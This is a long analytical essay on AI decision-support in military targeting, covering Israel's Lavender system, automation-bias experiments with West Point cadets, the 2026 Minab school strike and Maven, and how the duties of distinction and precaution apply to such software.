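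Senior commanders often had less information than the analysts. According to the Post, the reports they received did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former senior official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports always knew. A commander who wanted to check machine-generated targets more closely could not have told which ones they were.

Recent criticism concentrates on the design of the whole process. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), argue that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel, in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The Turkish state broadcaster's summary of his article, TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu*,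 is openly hostile to Israel, but it relays the allegation that when a strike killed someone the algorithm had marked, the army recorded that person as a terrorist. If this is true, no one could tell from the army's records how often Lavender had been wrong.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking it needs. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, reports the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. The samples were nationally representative in seven countries but covered only urban adults in China and Russia. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly, people with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

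Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wingtips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

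In each round, participants gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", whether its source had been extensively tested or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. The main analysis covers AI advice in the five easier rounds, in which all three features were visible and participants could check the advice.

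Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of those trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the matched public. These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the total includes trials in which the advice was correct. When the researchers modelled only the trials with wrong advice, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

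The study also found algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice from a machine, in about 44 per cent of trials for cadets and 45 per cent for the public. This result is difficult to interpret because the researchers counted a failure to switch after correct advice as aversion. The design would produce about 524 easy trials with AI advice for 236 cadets, and the analysis contains 516, so it seems to include many trials in which the cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

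Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when the advice was labelled as coming from an extensively tested source and in 4.6 per cent when the source was labelled as still being tested. The label made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the label in the experiment had no connection with whether the advice was right. For officers, responding to confidence ratings in this way is safe only to the extent that the ratings are accurate, and a test result from one war may not hold in the next.

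Explanations of how the software reached its answer are not a reliable remedy either. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that made users verify the output independently worked best. High accuracy can also make people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. B. similarly said that staff cut their checks to a few seconds after seeing that Lavender was usually right.

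The West Point results are encouraging for training, but the task was much easier than reviewing a Lavender target. The cadets formed their own view before they saw the advice, and the evidence was in the picture in front of them. Each judged ten aircraft, with no superior demanding more. The reviewers in Abraham's account began with the machine's conclusion and had little besides the target's voice to check it against. The experiment also can't show how much a longer review would help, because everyone in it worked in a hurry.

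The Israeli officers said they knew that about one result in ten was wrong and had permission to act anyway, so training against automation bias would not have solved the problem they described. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that an armed force's senior people are at fault if the procedures they write tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

### People make mistakes without machines too

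Defenders of these systems reply that critics compare them with an ideal human analyst who doesn't exist. B. told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Neustein (2026), in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*, calls Lavender an inevitable part of the conflict. According to Lebanon24's summary, she argues that the hostages and foreign pressure for a short war left Israel too little time to vet targets by hand. Relying on people alone might have pushed the army towards cruder methods, and human reviewers have biases of their own.

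There is good evidence that people make mistakes in this kind of work. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and immediate feedback, the West Point cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly. The matched public identified 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Machines have caused similar disasters, as when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

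No published study has tested Lavender and the analysts it replaced on the same names to see which was more accurate. The Post reported that an internal Israeli audit found one language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military who supports the use of AI, told the paper that the technology had transformed the pace of targeting but probably not the quality.

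Software can also repeat a single mistake many times. An analyst who misreads a file endangers the people near one target, but if engineers label a civil defence worker as a fighter in the training data, the software gives higher scores to everyone with similar habits. Analysts' mistakes are a good reason to give them better tools and to use software to challenge their conclusions, but not to drop their check, because an analyst with different evidence can catch the software's mistakes.

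### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer's approval is a real check only if the reviewer could have found a mistake and stopped the strike. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) says a decision-maker needs training, information, time and procedures. The accounts from Gaza show that the reviewer also needs authority to refuse and protection from punishment for refusing.

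The time a review needs depends on the target. Ten seconds may be enough to compare three visible features of an aircraft. Membership of an armed group isn't visible, and an analyst who has to listen to calls and find out who now carries a phone may need hours. A minimum review time would help, but an analyst can spend an hour reading a misleading file and still be misled. Anna Rosalie Greipl, in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), thinks time limits and similar safeguards are unlikely to be enough, because the assumptions built into the software shape what the reviewer sees. Her example is a system for detecting threatening movement that flags a disabled civilian whose way of walking was not in its training data. A reviewer with the same assumptions about normal movement will probably accept the flag.

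Reviewers therefore need evidence that the software didn't use. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people and is wrong about 100 of them. An analyst with separate evidence, such as a human source or the original recording of a call, might catch 75 of the mistakes, while an analyst who sees only the data that misled the software may catch hardly any. A second algorithm that uses the same phone records adds little, and so does a confidence score, because it comes from the system under review. Reviewers also need to know which parts of the file came from software.

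Authority to refuse means a target stays off the list until the reviewer is satisfied. NATO's process gives analysts something like this power during target development. The officers in Abraham's account said they were expected to treat Lavender's output as an order, so a reviewer with doubts could do little except check for a female voice. Analysts also need a way to warn people above their immediate superior. Unit 8200 used to let junior analysts take concerns directly to top commanders, but two former senior leaders told the Post that the emphasis on technology had weakened this practice.

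An analyst's formal authority to refuse a target means little if using it damages their career. When superiors judge a target cell by the number of targets it produces, every refusal counts against the person who makes it, and the shouting that B. described also discourages refusals. A force can tell from its own records whether reviewers feel free to refuse. If its software is wrong about one person in ten and its reviewers approve all 1,000 names in a day, they have let through about 100 mistakes.

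## What went wrong before the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit a school in the southern town of Minab during lessons and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American planners had to establish whether the building was a military site, and recent satellite pictures would have shown them that it was a school. Officers in Gaza had a harder decision to make, because photographs can't establish whether a person belongs to an armed group.

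The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its report. The fullest account of the inquiry comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times ran Bloomberg's article in September 2026 under the title *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*.

### An old record of the site

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the most powerful force in Iran's military. The compound next door houses a coastal defence missile brigade, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). The school taught the children of IRGC personnel and children from poor local families, some of them from the Baluchi minority.

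American intelligence had identified the site as a military compound years before the strike. The school opened in 2016, and Human Rights Watch (2026) traced the change in satellite pictures. Two watchtowers less than 50 metres from the building disappeared that year. A new street entrance, with no guard post, let people reach the school without going through the compound. Builders had finished the walls between the school and the base by 2017. By August 2017 the courtyard had football pitch lines. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground.

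Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI* explains that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the database of potential targets, in which each site has a "basic encyclopedia" entry. As early as 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database. It isn't publicly known why nobody copied the note across. Almost seven years later, the entry still wrongly described the site as an IRGC facility.

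### The last days of February

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and the force hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The order left less time to finalise targets. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and Central Command put the IRGC's navy high on its list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven, the command's targeting platform, under its old classification, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.

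In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing such a list. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes. That work includes assessing how each target serves the operation's objectives, which is separate from establishing what a building is used for, so the officials' account does not prove that anyone cut target verification to minutes. But people who spend hours on a list open files and look at pictures, and the faster method probably removed some of those chances to notice a playground.

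Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and the officials could not explain why they thought so. At Minab, staff apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that the file was sound. People who believe software is checking the age of the data have less reason to check it themselves. The automation bias in the West Point experiment was different, because cadets there received wrong advice and had to decide whether to follow it.

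Commanders did receive warnings from elsewhere. CNN's Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's summary of CNN's reporting, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike* (2026), describes repeated warnings to verify the old intelligence again.

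Civilian harm mitigation teams might also have looked at the site. The Biden administration built up these teams after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Their work includes mapping where civilians are and proposing less harmful ways to strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the teams in 2025, cutting their staff by roughly 90 per cent to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Bryant, a former adviser to the programme and once a targeting specialist in special operations, told ProPublica that he couldn't help thinking of what-ifs as he followed the news from Minab.

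The civilian harm team did not review the site before the strike. Officials blame both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning and operations. Such reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, so planners could skip them without breaking a rule.

### The strike and the dead

According to Amnesty International, American and Israeli air strikes began at 9.45 a.m. Iranian time, and the provincial governor said the school was struck an hour later. It was a Saturday, the start of Iran's working week. UN investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base. They found that one missile hit the school's lower floor and another shortly afterwards hit the upper floor, where children had moved, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026).

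Joseph Orenstein counts three strikes instead of two in his legal analysis, which Iran Chamber reposted as *When Intelligence Fails*. He writes that the principal moved pupils to an interior prayer room after the first explosion and called their parents to collect them, and that the next missile hit that room. According to an AP reconstruction, the number of munitions that hit the school is still unknown.

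A pilot who sees people queuing outside a target can hold fire, but a ship's crew launching a Tomahawk from beyond the horizon cannot see them. The people who could have recognised the school therefore had to do so before the launch.

The record may have been missing a medical clinic inside the compound as well as the school. Human Rights Watch also saw a clear impact on the clinic's roof. State media said the clinic had opened in January 2025, and a file from before 2016 would have contained neither building. Public evidence doesn't show whether the clinic was an intended target.

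Iranian officials and state media supplied most of the published death tolls, and the tolls differ. The UN mission used figures the Minab prosecutor released on 9 April, according to *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The early figure of 175 came from Iranian authorities who spoke to the New York Times, according to a second Human Rights Watch report (2026). State media's figure of 168 appears in two forms, one of them in AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

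| Deaths | Children among them | Origin of the figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 150 | At least 123 | Not stated | Los Angeles Times |
| 156 | 120 pupils | Minab prosecutor | Báo Gia Lai |
| More than 165 | Most of the dead were under 12 | Iranian health officials | ProPublica |
| 168 | Most of the dead | Iranian state media | AP |
| At least 175 | Not stated | Iranian authorities | Human Rights Watch |
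| 182 | 168 | Iranian state media | Cohen |

The highest total may come from a misunderstanding. It is the sum of 168 children and 14 adults, but AP gives 168 as the number of all the dead. The prosecutor's count is the better figure to use because it is later and more specific than the first reports, but nobody outside Iran has published a complete list of names.

### Conflicting accounts of the cause

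| Account | Cause it gives | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Officials involved in the Pentagon inquiry | An accumulation of small failures, including old data, rushed planning, reliance on Maven and missing civilian harm staff | Their knowledge of the unreleased findings |
| CNN's sources | Commanders who bypassed warnings about old intelligence | Anonymous interviews |
| Palantir | A cause outside its software | A company statement |
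| White House | None settled | Statements by the president and his staff |
| UN fact-finding mission | A reckless failure to verify the target | Interviews, imagery, munitions analysis and official Iranian statements |

Palantir's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that staff who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. Both points fit the officials' account. The software may have worked as specified while its users relied on a check that nobody had built.

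Palantir's denial therefore doesn't settle who should have corrected the staff's belief. Several former senior officers work for the company, and some of them keep the software running from inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa. If these former officers knew what the staff expected of Maven, they could have told the staff that the expectation was wrong, but nothing published shows whether they knew.

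President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and in June he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but he also suggested, without offering evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments might be "AI generated". He doubted that there could be a conclusive report. When the UN mission published its findings on 17 September, the White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In these statements, neither Trump nor his administration disputed a specific fact about how the school became a target.

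The UN mission, a panel of three independent experts, found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It concluded that the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the base. It found no sign that the school was in military use. The school had murals on its outer walls, a school sign and playgrounds, all publicly visible before the strike, according to The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. The mission judged that the United States was reckless, not merely negligent, in failing to update the databases and confirm the target, because it knew of "a substantial risk of striking a civilian object."

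The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than the one a criminal court would apply, and its published list of evidence includes no American targeting files. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Gabor Rona (2026) accepts the findings about Iran's own crimes as convincing but thinks the mission could have said more to support its conclusions about the United States. The criticism is fair on recklessness, because that finding depends on what particular people knew. CNN's report of the bypassed warnings would help to prove recklessness, but a commander who knows that many files are old knows less than one who has heard that this building might be a school.

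The mission and the Pentagon officials also give different accounts of why the site was struck. Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* says the mission reported that the United States had acted on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was there. The officials who described the Pentagon inquiry cited an outdated classification and said the site was chosen because it belonged to the IRGC's navy. Both accounts could be right if a report about the commander raised the compound's priority and the outdated classification led planners to treat the school as one of its buildings. If the report placed the commander in the school itself, the strike would look less like a database error and more like a decision to act on an unconfirmed tip.

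Some commentators also hold Iran responsible. The introduction to Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, mentions the question of why Iran would put a school beside a military facility. The location exposed the children to danger from any attack on the base, but it doesn't explain why planners aimed at the school, which had its own walls and entrance.

### Which change would probably have prevented it?

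A correct database entry would have been the surest protection. If the analyst's note had reached the DIA's database in 2019, planners would have seen a school beside a naval base, and every later step would have started with correct information, however little time the staff had. The possible report about a commander makes it less certain that this would have prevented the strike, but the officer approving it would still have had to decide openly whether to fire at a school on a school day.

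Bad data only partly explains the strike. A database that covers a whole country will always contain some old entries, so a careful force checks each entry again before it attacks. CNN's sources say commanders had been told to expect old entries in this case. A new check in February would very probably have saved the school, because a reviewer with one recent picture would have seen the football pitch.

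Checking the targets need not have taken long. Suppose an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare a target's entry with a recent satellite image. Checking 1,000 targets would then take 250 hours, which 32 analysts could finish in one eight-hour shift. Some targets would need much longer, but a quick look could have identified those.

The military case for a large, sudden opening strike is a weak reason to include an unchecked building at the corner of a coastal base. The planners could have left that building off the first day's list and still hit the rest of the compound on schedule.

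Strengthening the civilian harm team is a less certain remedy. Its reviews would have covered the civilian surroundings of the base, and they are meant to find sites such as a school next door. But the officials said it was unclear whether a review would have raised questions about Minab. Ten people dividing 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day would have had less than five minutes for each, although they could have reviewed sites near homes first. Restoring the team's nine lost posts would not have helped while commanders kept it out of planning. The strike would have been less likely if the team had had both its full staff and a role in planning.

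Removing Maven would probably have changed less, because the false entry would have remained in the database. Staff at Central Command, working more slowly, might have copied the same mistake by hand. A similar error happened without AI in 1999, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after planners relied on maps and databases that did not show its new location.

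But Maven and the haste are hard to separate. Without software that could assemble a target list in minutes, the staff might have had to tell the White House that it could not prepare 1,000 targets by the chosen date, or could do so only by starting earlier. A smaller list might have left out the Minab site until later. In that sense, AI made it practical to obey an order that left too little time to check the targets.

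Better software could also have helped. Palantir has since given Maven a function that looks for errors in intelligence, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. Had it existed in February, it might have checked the old entry against newer pictures of the school. The alert would have gone to a command whose leaders, if CNN's sources are right, had already set aside warnings about the same problem. They might still have acted on it, because a specific alert about a school is harder to ignore than a general warning about old files.

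On the present evidence, the old entry made the mistake possible, and commanders' most avoidable failure that week was going ahead without checking again. The case against Maven is weaker because it depends mainly on a few officials' accounts of what staff believed the software did.

### The unpublished inquiry

The Pentagon had not released a report by early December 2026. A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted findings in April, and officials told Bloomberg in September that the work had been nearly complete for several months. On 17 November, the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) were still relying on evidence available to outsiders to judge the strike's lawfulness in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*.

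Central Command also withheld information from other parts of the armed forces. After a notable strike, DIA analysts normally carry out a third stage of damage assessment, reviewing all the relevant imagery and intelligence. According to Cohen, nobody had ordered that stage by early July, and only a handful of officers could read what the investigators had learned from interviews. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the command needed more time because the failures went back years. American forces were still striking Iran, and other planners who might have been using equally old entries could not learn from the case.

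The report could show whether Maven displayed the date of the Minab entry and whether anyone opened a picture taken after 2017. It might also name the officers who bypassed the warnings and establish whether those warnings mentioned this site. The legal adviser's part in the approval is also still unknown, as is the origin of the report about a senior commander.

Outsiders also cannot tell how many other targets had the same defect. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told the Senate in May that the school strike was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes, according to the Miami Herald. Human rights groups and news organisations have documented others. If the warnings about old intelligence covered much of the target list, then to find out how often it hit the wrong building, the command would need to compare every entry it used with images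 from the time of the strike.

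## Can an attacker meet the duties of distinction and precaution with AI?

The planners of the Minab strike had a legal duty to check their target. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its objective is military, and customary international law binds the United States to the same core duty. Opinio Juris' *The Need for Speed* (2024) calls this a positive obligation that makes distinction work in practice. An attacker has to find out what the target is, and can't assume it is military just because nothing has suggested that it is civilian.

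### What "feasible" covers

Like NATO, a 1996 treaty on mines and booby-traps cited by Human Rights Watch defines "feasible" as practicable or practically possible. It counts "humanitarian and military considerations" among the circumstances that matter. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, reads this to mean that an attacker must take a precaution if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantages, which may be delay, extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops or fighters who escape. Most rules of the law of war don't allow this weighing. For example, a state can't justify deliberately bombing civilians by arguing that sparing them would have put it at too great a military disadvantage.

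Suppose a better program would halve the number of civilians on a target list but take a week to install. If 20 of every 100 people on the list are civilians, the program would remove ten of them, and a week's delay seems easy to justify. If one in 100 is a civilian, it would remove one civilian for every 200 names, and the commander has a better argument for going ahead without it.

Verification also starts long before an officer sees a name. In Wolf's account, commanders first decide which group they may lawfully attack, then choose a method for recognising its members and the features to look for. Software or staff sort people by those features, and someone then finds the right person. A failure at any of these stages can kill a civilian, so Wolf argues that the duty to verify covers them all. In Gaza, Lavender reportedly sorted people and "Where's Daddy?" located them. If 90% of the names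 are right and the tracked phone is with its owner 90% of the time, only about 81% of strikes would be aimed at the intended fighter.

### Does a tight schedule reduce the duty?

A commander who orders 1,000 strikes in a day leaves the staff less time to check each target than one who orders 100. Some lawyers treat that pace as one of the circumstances that determine how much checking is feasible, so in their view a faster campaign requires less of it. Others think the duty to verify targets limits how fast the commander may order strikes.

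The best official support for the first reading comes from the US Law of War Manual. According to the Department of Defense release, the 2023 revision affirms that the law does not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance", including in high-intensity conflict. They may rely on good-faith assessments of the information available at the time. Earlier wording, from 2015, went further by treating a precaution as not feasible if it put the mission or the force's own troops at greater risk. Just Security, a law and policy website, criticised that wording. Nearly every check that takes time carries some risk of that kind, so the wording would have left little of the duty to take precautions. The Pentagon has since revised it.

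Military lawyers who expect a war with a major power also worry about hesitation. Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the US Army's senior lawyer, warned that habits from one battlefield "may get you killed on another" (quoted in *LTG Pede on the COIN/CT hangover, ROE, war-sustaining targets, and much more*, 2020). He was mainly criticizing policy limits in rules of engagement and expected strict compliance with the law to continue, so his warning is weak support for a smaller duty to verify. But *Violent, Vicious, and Fast* (Modirzadeh, 2025) describes a wider effort by some American military lawyers to set out how the law applies to large-scale combat against an adversary such as China. Their views could influence which precautions the United States regards as feasible.

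Human Rights Watch takes the second reading. It argues that a force can't choose an AI-enabled method that leaves no time for checks and then use the lack of time as an excuse. The only authority it cites for that step is an article by Dorsey and Bo. *Precautionary measures in urban warfare* (2019), an ICRC blog post that gives only its author's view, reaches a similar conclusion from the treaty. It reasons that because Article 57 sets no start date for the duty to verify, commanders must gather information well before an attack. If they still know too little, the law may require them to slow down or hold fire.

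The post also points out that feasibility depends on rank. A watch officer can't hire analysts or postpone a campaign, but a senior commander can, so the duty may extend to the highest levels of command. It cites the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international tribunal's prosecutor. The committee wrote that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" to evaluate potential targets.

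For planned attacks, the second reading is more convincing. If every self-imposed deadline counted as a circumstance, an attacker could escape the duty by setting a short one. Wolf's comparison gives a better result because it accounts for the harm that delay would cause. When a launcher is about to fire, waiting may lead to deaths, so a brief check may be all the law requires. When a headquarters will still be there next week, waiting a day does little harm.

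Lawyers judge targeting decisions by the standard of the reasonable commander, meaning what a competent officer in the same position would have concluded from the information that was available or that he or she could reasonably have obtained. The standard protects an officer who checks carefully and turns out to be wrong, but gives much less protection to one who acts on software output without asking how often the software makes mistakes.

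AI can also increase what the duty of precaution requires. The ICRC post suggests that it may be unfair to hold a poorly equipped force to the same standard as one with advanced technology for verifying targets. If software can compare an old database entry with this month's satellite picture in seconds, a force that owns the software has little excuse for skipping the check.

### What "90 per cent accurate" can hide

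A commander who does ask about mistakes may get a misleading answer. Suppose a territory has 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 of them fighters. A classifier, which is software that sorts people into groups, flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the civilians. The 3 per cent figure sounds low, but the list has 27,000 fighters and 29,100 civilians, because civilians outnumber fighters by about 32 to one. If engineers cut the share of civilians wrongly flagged to 0.3 per cent, the list would have 2,910 civilians, and about 90 per cent of the people on it would be fighters.

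| | 3 per cent of civilians flagged | 0.3 per cent of civilians flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 27,000 | 27,000 |
| Fighters missed | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 29,100 | 2,910 |
| Fighters as a share of the list | 48 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Adults sorted correctly | 96.8 per cent | 99.4 per cent |

A supplier could truthfully describe either version as "90 per cent accurate", since each finds nine in ten fighters. The share of all adults sorted correctly is even less useful. The worse version scores 96.8 per cent, but a program that flagged nobody would score 97 per cent. A commander needs to know what share of the people on the list are civilians. Lavender's reported error rate of about one in ten was that kind of figure, though it came from a single sample.

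Even the right figure holds only for the population in which it was measured. In a district where three adults in 1,000 are fighters, the better classifier would list slightly more civilians than fighters. The figure also gets worse as a war goes on. If half the 30,000 fighters die or leave and the civilians stay, the civilian share of the list rises from 10 per cent to 18 per cent with no change to the software.

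Whoever chooses the software's threshold for flagging people, a seemingly technical setting, also decides how much verification a target gets. Wolf gives the example of a list that is 99 per cent correct but misses half the fighters, because only half of them show every feature the software looks for. If officers also accept people who show most of the features, the list will include more fighters and more civilians.

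Under Article 50, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A flagged person on the worse list is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, so the flag can't remove the doubt. Wolf thinks using a method with an extremely high error rate may amount to an indiscriminate attack if human reviewers don't correct the errors. He thinks a force should measure the error rate first, because nobody can judge the value of further precautions without knowing it.

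A list that is 90 per cent correct is harder to judge, because the treaty sets no numerical limit on doubt. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of certainty for attacks, partly because armed forces don't work that way. A soldier who may soon come under fire has to accept more doubt than a staff deciding when to bomb a house. But the 90 per cent figure describes the whole list, while Article 57 requires the attacker to verify the objective of each attack. An officer who knows that about 2,900 people on the list are civilians, and who has the means to check further but accepts the list as it is, hasn't done everything feasible.

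American policy has moved in this direction. Before 2023, the manual stated that no rule inhibited commanders in doubtful cases from acting on the information they had, according to the text reproduced by Lawfare. The new version requires commanders to decide in good faith and ties that decision to the duty to verify.

*DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) repeats the old objection that any presumption of civilian use moves the burden of proof from the defender, who knows what a building is for, to the attacker, who doesn't. The objection is fair for a closed warehouse deep in enemy territory. It is weaker when the attacker has satellites and dozens of data feeds, and it doesn't work for a person on a list like Lavender's, who can't correct a record he doesn't know exists.

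### Can software leave a doubtful case open?

Engineers can set a classifier to return "unknown" when a score falls in a middle range. Language models, which now help draft target reports, are less predictable because they can produce a fluent answer with or without the facts.

Models differ in how often they guess on questions they can't answer correctly, and developers can measure this by counting the guesses. But a test of general knowledge includes no drone video or badly translated phone calls, so a low guessing rate on it wouldn't show how often the model would guess about a building or a suspect.

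Abstaining also helps only if the software has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. When a Hamas member gives his phone to his brother, the phone's history still matches a fighter's, and a classifier that relies on that history has no basis for abstaining. The staff must also know that, under the presumption of civilian status, they should treat an "unknown" person as a civilian until they learn more. If the display leaves the label off, an officer could think no one is there.

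### Judgements that depend on context

Distinction often depends on what a person is doing at that moment. Article 41 of the Protocol forbids attacks on someone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or who is too badly wounded to defend himself, as long as he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. The protection covers anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise, as out of the fight. Raised hands are a conventional signal that a vision system might learn. A man crawling away from a burning vehicle is harder to judge, because he may be badly hurt or moving to a better firing position.

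Civilians lose their protection only for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Wolf gives the example of someone transporting munitions for an armed group. Software could in principle detect the transport itself, which is what makes the person a target, but it usually relies on a proxy, a feature that tends to accompany such conduct, such as frequent changes of phone. A uniform is also a proxy, but a far more reliable one in a war between regular armies. A driver who once carried shells may also now be carrying flour. If he is a civilian and not a member of the group, he has regained his protection, and a database that still lists him as hostile is out of date.

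Software is more promising for detecting that a building's use has changed. It can compare thousands of pictures and flag a new wall or playground, like those at Minab. It would have more trouble with a school that fighters have occupied, or one they left last night, because the building may look the same from above.

*LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024) argues that following such rules is harder than it looks, because the laws of war are abstract, differ in kind, and must be applied with the whole situation in mind. Schieman wrote soon after ChatGPT's release, and language models have since become far better at applying written rules to cases described in words. Describing the case is now the harder part, because a camera may not show why a man is running or what is in his truck.

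Human Rights Watch objects to systems that replace the law's qualitative assessments with probabilities. People also act on probabilities, even if they don't put numbers on them. But a single score leaves out information the officer needs. From a score of 85, the officer can't tell whether the remaining doubt is about the man's identity, his role in the group or whether he has just surrendered.

Some tasks involve few of these judgements. Israel's Harpy homes in on radar signals, so its users don't have to judge whether the target is surrendering, but they still have to consider whether civilians live nearby.

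### Does decision-support software need a weapons review?

Article 36 requires states to review a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, think reviews should treat software that recommends targets as part of the means and methods of warfare. A state might instead decide that such software needs no review because it isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense. Assaad and Dorsey's view is better for any program that influences whom a force attacks, since bad advice can lead the force to hit the wrong house with a lawful bomb.

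Assaad and Dorsey accept that Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed a review, because the problems came mainly from how the army used them. For example, a lawyer might approve a program on the assumption that analysts will confirm each result with two other sources, and a commander might later drop that requirement. The approval would be more useful if it recorded the measured error rate and the checks it depended on.

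A further problem is that systems can change after they are reviewed. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, notes that the review process includes follow-up reviews for weapons that change or "learn" on the battlefield. Assaad and Dorsey want repeated reviews for decision-support software too, including when its purpose changes. Maven, for example, began as a tool for analysing video, and its users later turned it to targeting. The Pentagon has since replaced the language model inside it.

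In the classifier example, if an update raised the share of civilians wrongly flagged from 0.3 to 3 per cent, the share of fighters on the list would fall from 90 to 48 per cent, and the screen could look exactly the same. A test on 1,000 people known to be civilians would probably expose the fault, with about 30 wrong flags instead of three. But finding those 1,000 people is difficult. Human Rights Watch believes that the army trained Lavender without data on any confirmed civilians, and a force with no such data can't run the test.

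Human Rights Watch notes that simulations and trials before use give only a partial picture of how AI systems fail, and that data from one war may not suit another. It argues that an attacker who can't anticipate a system's behaviour lacks the information the law requires, and that withdrawing the system after it fails is too late. But a full legal review of every minor patch would delay fixes that protect civilians. A new function, a new theatre of war or a change in the measured error rate is a stronger reason to repeat the review than a minor patch.

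### The case that AI improves compliance

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument that machines could follow the law of war in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. On his view, machines need only do better than the soldiers they replace. As Schieman summarises the argument, robots would not act out of fear, anger or frustration. They could carry better sensors, process more information and hold back when soldiers would fire to protect themselves. Arkin cited a US Army survey in which soldiers returning from Iraq expressed permissive attitudes towards the abuse of civilians.

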